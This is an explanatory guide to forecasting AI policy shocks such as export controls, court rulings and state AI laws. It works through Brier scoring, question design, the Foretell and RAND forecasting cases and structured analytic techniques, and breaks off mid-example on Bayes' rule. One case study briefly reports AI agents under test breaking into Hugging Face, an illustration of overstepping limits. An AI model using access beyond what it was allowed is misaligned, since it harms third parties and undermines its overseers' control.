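# How labs, funders and governments can forecast AI policy and geopolitical shocks

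## Political shocks to AI work and how forecasts are scored

A political shock is a political or geopolitical event that changes, within weeks or months, what an AI developer, funder or regulator can or must do. Export controls, new laws, court rulings, summits and wars can have this effect. Forecasting a shock means giving a probability to a defined event before the outcome is known, then comparing that probability with the outcome. Intelligence agencies, consultants and competitive forecasters have worked on this for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI.

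Four cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range of political shocks. On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put new export controls on advanced chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule also controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of some closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the new administration dropped the rule on 13 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

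In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems. A judge in California had ruled against the government in a related case a month earlier, and that ruling still stood (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

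New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Forecasters still have to estimate whether the law will take effect as planned. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the Diffusion Rule also had a fixed date but was dropped before then.

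The last case began with an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quoted the state's claim that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

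AI developers want forecasts of such events because they come with so little notice. On the same day as the California suit, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on chip exports without prior notice or public comment. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that sellers would need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and that companies with pending sales had 90 days to get them. That is too little time to move a data centre. A developer that had planned to rent chips in Malaysia, for safety research for example, needed to know the probability of such a rule in the summer, when it could still sign for capacity elsewhere.

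Funders face a slower version of the problem. A grant to study how to enforce the Diffusion Rule could easily have outlasted the rule, which was in place for just under four months. Governments cause many of these shocks, but they too must guess what courts, other governments and companies will do. None of the three can prevent most of the shocks it forecasts. On a June 2026 panel that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) wrote up, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that disaster managers judge success by how much harm is avoided when a disaster happens anyway.

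### Three traditions

Intelligence analysis is the oldest tradition relevant to this work. Analysts in government agencies combine secret and public information into written judgments for officials. After wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, US agencies relied more on structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures for making an analyst's assumptions, evidence and alternatives explicit. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) lists the habits of mind that the techniques are meant to counter. One is mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave much as one's own would. An American analyst predicting Beijing's response to a chip rule could easily make this mistake.

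In the commercial tradition of political-risk advice, firms such as Eurasia Group and Control Risks sell companies and investors analysis of how politics may affect their business, for example whether a government will seize a mine or sanctions will close a market. They usually provide a briefing, a country rating or a set of scenarios, along with access to the author. Most of this work goes only to paying clients, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

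Forecasting tournaments are the youngest of the three and the most concerned with scoring. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring contests in which forecasters assigned probabilities to world events, such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a given date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited members of the public. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had long studied forecasting and helped lead the project, called the small group who did best superforecasters. ForecastBench, run by the economist Ezra Karger, now measures AI systems against them.

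### Puzzles, mysteries and complexities

Intelligence writers sort analysts' questions by the kind of answer they have. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the 2010s, did much to popularize the scheme. A *puzzle* has an answer that already exists, though somebody may be hiding it, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A *mystery* has no answer yet because it depends on choices people haven't made. A *complexity* involves many actors and systems that react to one another, often in unprecedented ways, so even listing the possible outcomes is hard.

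AI policy has examples of all of these. The number of security incidents OpenAI knew of in the summer of 2026 is a puzzle. California accused the company of withholding the full list, but that list, or the records needed to compile one, exists, and a subpoena can be used to get it. That November, it was a mystery whether all the judges of the appeals court would agree to rehear Anthropic's case.

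The war with Iran was closer to a complexity. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Banks and other businesses in the region lost digital services. Fortune (2026) connected the damage to the rapid growth of data centres in the Gulf. Many people could have estimated the probability of war, but far fewer would have thought to write a forecasting question about cloud computing in Bahrain.

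A single event can change type as it approaches. In the summer of 2026 the November chip rule was a mystery, because officials could still have chosen otherwise. By the second week of November a 132-page text existed, so for everyone outside the department the question had become a puzzle that a well-placed lobbyist might solve with a phone call. An institution's effort is best spent on finding the answer to a puzzle, but on estimating probabilities carefully for a mystery. For complexities, the best available forecast may cover only a broad class of event, such as a physical attack on any commercial data centre in the Gulf within a year, with the rest of the effort going into preparation. Most of the events that worry an AI developer look like mysteries, with one or two parts that are puzzles.

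### Probabilities and base rates

After a shock, people tend to find it obvious. California's lawyers called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". They may be right, but Tetlock complained on the Harvard panel that people often can predict very little and then have great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. The remedy is to record dated, numerical forecasts beforehand.

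A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a defined event, such as 0.3 for "a US state sues OpenAI over the break-in by 30 November". It is a judgmental forecast if people or AI systems reach the number by weighing evidence rather than by running a single statistical model. Nearly all forecasts of AI policy are judgmental because there are too few past cases to fit a model to.

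Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable past cases. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and took them to suggest that the full court would likely rehear Anthropic's challenge. Calculating a base rate also requires the total number of major rulings of that sort where the losing side asked for a rehearing. The rate depends heavily on which cases are used for comparison. Federal appeals courts grant only a small fraction of all requests for a full-court rehearing, so a forecaster who starts from every request begins at a few per cent, while one who starts from prominent fights over executive power might begin above half. Both starting points are plausible,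 and a careful forecaster would consider both before adjusting for the details of the case.

### The Brier score

Tetlock told the panel that good forecasting rests on two properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. *Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (Tetlock calls this resolution, but forecasters also use that word for the settlement of a question.) Someone who gives every question the long-run average probability may have excellent calibration but no discrimination, so their forecasts would not help anyone make a decision.

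The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both properties in one figure. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; square the gap; average over all the forecasts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ the probability given to event $i$ and $o_i$ its outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version summed over both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Some tournament results use that version, so it is worth checking which one a published score follows.

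The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $f$. The score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

which is smallest when $f = p$. The best policy is therefore to state what one believes. A lawyer who privately thinks 30% and writes 50% to be safe adds 0.04 to the expected score.

This worked example uses real events and two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who each gave a probability two months before each deadline. Ana varied the probability from event to event, while Ben always said 50%.

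| Event | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule requirements take effect on 15 May 2025 | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act by 30 April 2026 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Appeals court panel rules for Anthropic by 30 September 2026 | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A US state sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in by 30 November 2026 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
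| Commerce requires chip export licences for more countries by 30 November 2026 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.15** | | **0.25** |

Ben scores 0.25 whatever happens, because his forecast is always off by 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. A forecaster who claims to know nothing would get the same score. Ana does better despite one bad miss, on California. Five questions can prove little, though. If California had waited until December, the same forecasts would have scored 0.07, less than half Ana's actual score.

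### Splitting the score

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to break the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

To calculate the parts, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ forecasts at probability $f_k$, and the share of its events that happened is $\bar{o}_k$. The share over all the events is $\bar{o}$. Then

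$$BS = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2$$

The variance depends only on the events, so forecasters can't change it. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. Discrimination lowers the score when event frequencies within groups differ from the overall frequency, and calibration error raises it when a group's stated probability differs from the frequency in that group.

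In the example, three of the five events happened, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both forecasters. Ben's discrimination is zero because all five events are in a single group, so the group's average is the overall average. Ben's calibration error is the square of 0.5 − 0.6, or 0.01, and 0.24 + 0.01 gives the 0.25 in the table. Ana has two groups. Both events at 0.8 happened, as did one of the three at 0.3. Ana's discrimination is therefore about 0.107 and the calibration error about 0.017, and 0.24 − 0.107 + 0.017 comes to 0.15. Most of Ana's calibration error arises because the 0.8 group has only two events, which can happen 0%, 50% or 100% of the time but never 80%.

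Splitting the score helps avoid mistaking a low score on rare events for skill. If a certain kind of shock happens in one year out of twenty, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and anyone who forecasts 5% every year will score about that. That is much better than Ben's 0.25, but the discrimination is zero. The fair comparison for a forecaster of rare shocks is therefore the score they would have gotten by always forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

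### Words that defeat scoring

Scoring a forecast requires a number, and experts often decline to give one. Tetlock's example is the phrase "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Suppose an adviser had written in September 2026 that a state lawsuit against OpenAI was a distinct possibility. After the suit, the adviser could say that the phrase meant 80%, for a squared gap of 0.04. Had there been no suit, the adviser could have said it meant 20%, and the gap would again be 0.04. A client who had read the phrase the opposite way would calculate 0.64 in either case. Nobody can score the phrase until someone picks a number for it, and by then everyone knows the outcome. Tetlock thinks experts avoid numbers because of their incentives. Prominent experts who commit to a number can at best keep the standing they have, and they lose some if they turn out to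 be wrong.

Vague words also mislead the people who must act on them. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favourable. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

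US intelligence agencies have since adopted a fixed seven-step scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each term still covers a range. If Morse's "likely" had that meaning, the squared gap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20 if the court agreed to a rehearing, and from 0.30 to 0.64 if it refused.

The detail in numerical forecasts is not always noise. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, coarsened them to match common verbal scales, including the seven steps that intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy before and after. The coarser versions were consistently less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule. Nor was the skill confined to people with special education or numerical ability. Many analysts still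 defend verbal estimates such as "likely" because they think world politics is too complex for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one, and that a number lends false rigour to a hunch. Another argument is that experts tend to be overconfident, so blurring their estimates might make them more accurate. The forecasters in the study were mostly not government analysts, and they knew they were being scored, so the result may not carry over in full to an office where nobody scores forecasts.

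## Turning an institution's decisions into forecast questions

A forecaster can earn an excellent Brier score on questions that nobody at the institution needed answered, so choosing the questions is a separate job from answering them. It starts with the leases, hires, grants and launches that somebody at the institution has to approve in the next twelve months. Starting from the news instead tends to produce forecasts of elections and summits that no one can connect to those decisions.

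The next step is to find the political facts that each decision depends on. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes a useful interview prompt. The interviewers asked people from government, industry and academia to imagine that relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley had gone better or worse over five years than they expected, and then to give the most likely reasons. The same prompt works for a lease, with people imagining that it is next December and signing was a mistake, and then explaining what happened.

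These are some decisions that organisations might have faced in December 2026, with an event to forecast for each.

| Decision | Political fact | Event to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A developer signs a lease for chips in Malaysia by March 2027 | Whether Washington grants licences under the November chip rule | Commerce licenses a shipment of AI chips to a Malaysian data centre by 28 February 2027 |
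| A developer staffs a team to report incidents within 72 hours | Whether New York's RAISE Act stays enforceable | A court suspends the Act's reporting duty by 30 June 2027 |
| A funder renews a two-year grant on enforcing chip controls | Whether the November rule outlives the grant | The licence requirement still covers all five countries on 31 December 2028 |
| A state regulator hires staff to read incident reports | Whether Congress overrides state AI laws | Congress enacts a law that overrides state reporting duties by 31 December 2027 |

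Each event then needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it happened. They should specify the actor, the act, the dates, the source that settles the matter and how unclear cases are treated. For example, the criteria for "Commerce licenses a shipment" have to accept a statement from the chipmaker or the data centre, because the department doesn't normally publish individual licences. A good test of draft criteria is to apply them to the last two or three years. If the answers differ from those the decision-maker would have given, the wording is wrong.

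It also helps to write down beforehand what probability would change the decision. Say the Malaysian lease is $10 million cheaper than one in the United States, but if the licence never comes the developer must find American capacity late and ends up $40 million worse off than if it had signed at home. With $p$ as the chance of no licence, Malaysia is the better choice when

$$10(1-p) > 40p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.2$$

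The forecast is worth commissioning if it could plausibly come out either above or below 20%. If everyone involved already puts the chance of refusal between 60% and 90%, the developer should sign at home and have its forecasters work on something else.

A question should come off the list once the decision it informs has been made. After the lease is signed, for example, nobody needs a weekly update on Malaysian licences. The forecasts already made should still count towards the forecasters' scores when the question's date arrives, because otherwise people will find reasons to retire questions where the forecasts look wrong.

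### Requirements

Intelligence agencies call the people who use their work "customers" and a customer's stated need for information a "requirement". In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence maintains a ranked list of topics, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, based on what the president and senior officials most want to know. Agencies use the ranking to decide where to put their collectors and analysts. Military staffs tie requirements more closely to action. Each of a commander's priority requirements supports a coming decision, and the staff set a time after which the answer is no longer useful.

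Research bodies that serve government do something similar. The Army War College's *AY 2026–27 Annual Estimate* (2026) lists 105 research questions sponsored by military commands. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the initiative takes requests from RAND's researchers and the policymakers they support, works out what they want to know, and breaks that into smaller questions for forecasters on its crowd-forecasting platform.

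At an AI developer, the forecasters' customers are the people who sign off on decisions, such as the head of compute, the general counsel and whoever runs safety research. A requirement can fit on one line, such as "Head of compute, Malaysian lease, due 1 March, would switch if the chance of refusal passes 20%." Someone senior to them all should rank the requirements every quarter, because forecasters can handle only a limited number of questions well. A funder's customers are its programme officers. Their grants run for years, so more of their questions will be about whether a policy will last as long as the work that depends on it.

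The weakness of this system is that customers ask about what already worries them. It is hard to imagine a head of compute in 2025 asking for a forecast of drone strikes on Gulf data centres. A sensible list therefore reserves perhaps a fifth of its space for questions the analysts propose, provided they can name a decision the answer would affect.

### Rigour and relevance

Leaders tend to ask questions like "Is Washington turning against us?" or "How bad will it get with China?", which are too vague to score. Tetlock and two colleagues write that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". The easiest questions to score are about published numbers and scheduled votes, but they may not matter to anyone.

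Tournament organisers have mostly put rigour first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo, argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance. That made sense when the aim was to learn whether crowds could forecast at all, because such a test needs many questions in a short time. But it meant the tournaments measured skill on more clear-cut questions than most officials face. The memo recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions and have a simple, formal way to request more.

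Ezra Karger gave similar advice on the June 2026 Harvard Kennedy School panel. He said researchers often start with the literature, which may be a poor starting point for policy-relevant work. He would start with the questions policymakers care about and then ask how forecasting can help.

Karger had already helped test one way of doing this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much their own estimate of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. A question's *value of information* is how much a forecaster should expect its answer to change their estimate,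 so a question about an event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen has a low value of information.

The researchers compared some of the interview questions with the AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because it comes from eight people predicting how their own views would change on one unusually difficult subject. The method also required a lot of resources, and McCaslin and colleagues now recommend writing one or two questions per interview. Still, the popular questions did badly enough to suggest that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is. Even the best interview question had only about 6% of the maximum possible value, and the best platform question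 had 0.28%. Any single event provides little information about a large issue, which is the reason to ask several questions together.

### Foretell

Foretell, a crowd-forecasting platform launched in 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was the fullest early attempt at this. It adapted Tetlock's proposal to use clusters of short-term questions that can each be scored and that together bear on a large debate. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the method with an example about technology and security in 2025.

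They began with two uncertainties, whether US–China tensions would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. Of the four combinations, they dropped falling tensions with a declining industry as unlikely. The remaining scenarios were "Tense Economic-Security Balance" (tensions rise, AI booms, and the Pentagon and the industry are at odds), "Virtually Integrated" (tensions ease, AI booms, and work goes remote and global) and "Domestic & Securitized" (tensions rise, the economy weakens, and AI firms rely on defence money).

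Next they broke each scenario into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it, and found one or more measurable indicators for each. Foretell's forecasters, about 1,000 people and mostly graduate students, saw the past values of each indicator and forecast future ones. Separately, a standard statistical method projected the past values forward. The gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection is the *trend departure*:

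$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

Dividing the gap between forecast and projection by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic series on one scale. For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so trade departed from its trend by 0.9 interval widths in the direction of higher tension. Three other indicators of tension scored 1.1 (visas for highly accomplished Chinese nationals), 0.5 (American opinion of China) and 0 (Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace). The average of all four is 0.6.

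| Predictor | Trend departure | Scenarios it favours |
|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Tense Balance, Domestic & Securitized |
| Pentagon spending on AI research | 0.2 | Tense Balance, Domestic & Securitized |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | Tense Balance, Virtually Integrated |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Domestic & Securitized |
| Remote work in technology | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated |

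Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were in a close race. Adding up the table's columns would instead have put Virtually Integrated far ahead, because of one indicator of remote work in a pandemic year. They chose not to add up the columns because they thought that, with so few indicators, doing so would magnify the errors in choosing and weighting them. That was sensible, but it left the last and most important step to judgment. The world of 2025 and 2026, with a booming industry, quarrels over chip sales to China and the Pentagon in court against Anthropic, looks a lot like Tense Balance, but the forecast can't be scored because nobody attached a probability to that scenario.

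When the first 16 indicators had resolved, CSET scored the individual forecasts by comparing the crowd's mean error with the projection's. In the same units as trend departure, the crowd's error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the true figure was $560 billion, so the crowd correctly forecast a shortfall from the projection but overestimated its size. The crowd beat the projection on nine indicators, lost on two and roughly tied on five. About half of its total advantage came from remote software jobs and visas for Chinese nationals, two series disrupted by the pandemic, which every forecaster knew about but the projection could not take into account. CSET also warned that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

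Foretell's second method involved the people who would use the forecasts. For the study of the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, Page interviewed or surveyed 17 people with a professional stake in the relationship and built 19 indicators from what they thought mattered. Ten expected the relationship to improve and seven did not. The two groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant margin on three indicators: public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue, and the value of their defence contracts. On all three, the crowd agreed more with the less hopeful group. An executive team that disagrees about Washington could do the same, and might find that the dispute comes down to a couple of numbers it can check. The method can't cover everything that matters, though, because some factors are too hard to measure, including AI regulation, which several participants called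 critical.

### RAND question 1554

CSET also built a set of scenarios for the chip trade. It tracked China's access to foreign chips through three indicators: China's total chip imports, American chip exports to China, and changes in chip export policy. Foretell later became INFER and then, in February 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In 2025, question 1554 on that platform covered changes in export policy without the other two indicators.

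The headline of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing and model weights "in 2025", but the criteria were narrower. A control counted only if it took effect between 1 May and 31 December, went beyond the January rule, and applied broadly rather than to a single country or entity. An official announcement, a Federal Register notice or a change to the export regulations also had to confirm it. The crowd's final forecast was 5% and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect.

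Yet 2025 was a turbulent year for chip controls, and this is why the main measures did not count:

| Date in 2025 | Measure | Why it fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Licence requirement for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Before 1 May; one country |
| 13 May | Commerce drops the January rule | Loosened controls |
| 13 May | Guidance on Huawei chips and on training Chinese AI models | Explained existing controls |
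| May to July | Licences for exports of chip-design software to China, imposed and then lifted | One country; not on the list of technologies |
| July and August | Washington promises, then grants, H20 licences | Loosened controls; one country |
| 8 December | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China | Loosened controls; one country |

The H20 requirement was the costliest omission. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement* explains that the government can restrict a particular manufacturer by private letter, and did so here. Such a letter need not appear in any of the official sources the question listed.

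Officials had told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), but about three months later they promised to license the sales.

The May guidance is a closer call than the table suggests. In the headline of its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed that the department was strengthening chip controls, and the criteria accepted official announcements as a source. But Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes the guidance as a warning to exporters about catch-all provisions already in the regulations, which fits the answer "no". The criteria would have been better with a sentence on whether guidance counts.

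Question 1554 was still worth asking. If any measure against China had counted, the answer would have been almost certain and the forecast would have told readers little. The broad kind of rule it described also matters to a developer renting chips in Malaysia, and such a rule did arrive on 16 November 2026, more than ten months after the window closed. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying the rule was meant to stop Chinese customers from remotely using data centres in the five countries. The problem is that a busy executive may read the headline and the 5% and conclude that 2025 will be quiet.

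### The question as a cluster

An institution writing a cluster of forecast questions on 1 February 2025 could have covered most of the relevant issues with four. Each question's window runs to the end of 2025 unless stated otherwise.

| Name | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| January rule | Will Commerce begin enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements on 15 May? | No |
| New licence | Will the US require a licence for any AI chip that American firms can sell to China without one today? | Yes, on 9 April |
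| Reversal | If so, will it then grant licences to sell that chip to Chinese customers? | Yes, in August |
| Broad rule | Will a new rule take effect that requires licences for AI chips in three or more additional countries? | No |

For all four questions, a chipmaker's filing to investors would count as a source alongside official notices, so that decisions sent by private letter are covered. The January rule question asks about enforcement because the Bureau of Industry and Security, when it dropped the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and left the formal rescission for later. A question that could be resolved only by the formal notice might have stayed open long after the rule had stopped mattering.

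Whether Washington reversed its licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip depends on whether "reversal" means promising licences, granting them or selling chips under them. Washington promised licences in July and granted some in August, but Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales under them by its autumn filing. It had sold $4.6 billion of the chip before the cut-off in the quarter when the requirement took effect. A "yes" would have misled someone who wanted to know how many chips were reaching China. A better question for that person would ask for a number, as Foretell did, such as Nvidia's revenue from China in the quarter to late October, which was $2.97 billion, against $8.14 billion a year earlier. Even a question about a published number needs a fallback clause, because the method behind the number can change. During the period, Nvidia switched from counting revenue by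 billing address to counting it by the customer's headquarters, and restated the older figures. CSET had to drop an indicator from the Pentagon study when the method behind an index changed.

The four answers are related because most of them resulted from one administration's bargaining with Beijing and its dislike of its predecessor's rule. Forecasters would probably have done well or badly on all four questions depending on whether they understood this in February, so together the questions are closer to one test of skill than to four.

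The cluster above would also have needed updating. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman recommend re-examining the breakdown whenever a question resolves in a surprising way, and timing reviews to the planning cycle. The cluster would have missed the December decision on the H200, because that chip already needed a licence in February. A review in August, when the first H20 licences came through, would have been the time to add a question about more powerful chips. The choice of verb would again have affected the answer. "Will the president announce by 31 December that Nvidia may sell a chip more powerful than the H20 to China?" resolves yes, but "Will Commerce publish a rule allowing it by then?" resolves no, because the rule came out on 15 January 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License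 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026).

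## Structured analytic techniques and the evidence for them

Intelligence agencies rely on structured analytic techniques to answer their questions. The techniques have also spread to police forces and corporate intelligence departments, so an AI policy team that hires a former analyst will probably get them too. They are easy to learn, but the evidence mostly suggests that the most famous of them don't make forecasts more accurate.

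### How the techniques became compulsory

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, did much to start the movement toward structured analytic techniques. He drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had studied the shortcuts people take when they judge probabilities. Heuer worried most about *confirmation bias*, in which an analyst settles on an explanation early, notices the evidence that fits it, and changes too little when that evidence turns out to be wrong. His remedy was to slow analysts down with written procedures. For years the intelligence agencies treated these as optional.

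That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment about Iraqi weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made the techniques mandatory, according to Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) set standards for finished analysis. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They should also name the indicators that would show which alternative is becoming more likely. Agencies treat the techniques as a way to meet these standards.

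Each technique is meant to counter a particular error in reasoning. Besides confirmation bias and mirror imaging, Artner and colleagues list *anchoring*, adjusting too little from the first important piece of information, and *groupthink*, preferring agreement over dissent. A related error is *satisficing*, accepting the first explanation that seems good enough.

An invented case can show how the main techniques work. On Monday 1 February 2027 the Commerce Department suspends all licences for AI chips bound for data centres in Southeast Asia. The notice is two sentences long and gives no reason. The American and Chinese presidents are due to meet in four weeks. A developer considering a data-centre lease in Malaysia has to decide by March.

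### Checking assumptions

A key assumptions check targets beliefs so familiar that nobody states them. The team writes down its current judgment and lists every assumption the judgment depends on. For each assumption, it asks what the evidence is, what would follow if the assumption were false, and whether it used to be true but no longer is. It then marks the assumptions that would overturn the judgment if they were false.

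Suppose the head of compute thinks the suspension will end in a few weeks. That view assumes that the government wants something it can get quickly, that the suspension doesn't cover chips already installed, and that a licence won't be revoked once granted. The last assumption looks weak because the US government repeatedly changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. It is also the most important for a lease lasting several years, but the discussion had so far covered only the next few weeks.

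Researchers have rarely tested this technique on its own. In their review of finished intelligence, Artner and colleagues found that the few documents with explicit assumption checks were especially clear about which statements were assumptions and which were judgments. They also found a National Intelligence Council memo that would have benefited from a check because it depended on a crucial assumption they thought was open to challenge. This is modest support, but the technique takes a small team perhaps an hour.

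### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's best-known invention and the one researchers have studied most. It is meant to counter confirmation bias and satisficing by having the analyst consider several explanations at once. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommended it for controversial issues and called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

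Analysis of competing hypotheses has eight steps. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and the significant evidence, then draws a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well because it can't help choose between them. Next, the analyst counts the inconsistencies under each hypothesis and favours the one with the fewest. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two items, reports on all the hypotheses and not only the favourite, and names signs to watch for.

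The team has three hypotheses for the suspended licences. The government may be collecting something to trade at the summit, it may have adopted a lasting security policy, or the licensing office may be behind with its work. In the first week, officials tell reporters that they will review the suspension after the summit, and the department briefs Congress on chips smuggled to China. The table gives an invented probability of seeing either piece of evidence if a given hypothesis were true, which statisticians call a *likelihood*. For ACH, the team rates evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its likelihood is below 0.5.

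| | Bargaining | Security policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials promise a review after the summit | 0.6 (consistent) | 0.1 (inconsistent) | 0.2 (inconsistent) |
| Department briefs Congress on smuggling | 0.3 (inconsistent) | 0.7 (consistent) | 0.1 (inconsistent) |
| **ACH: number of inconsistencies** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| Product of the likelihoods | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Bayes' rule: probability** | **67%** | **26%** | **7%** |

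ACH ties bargaining with security policy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes bargaining the clear favourite. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by its likelihoods and divides by the total:

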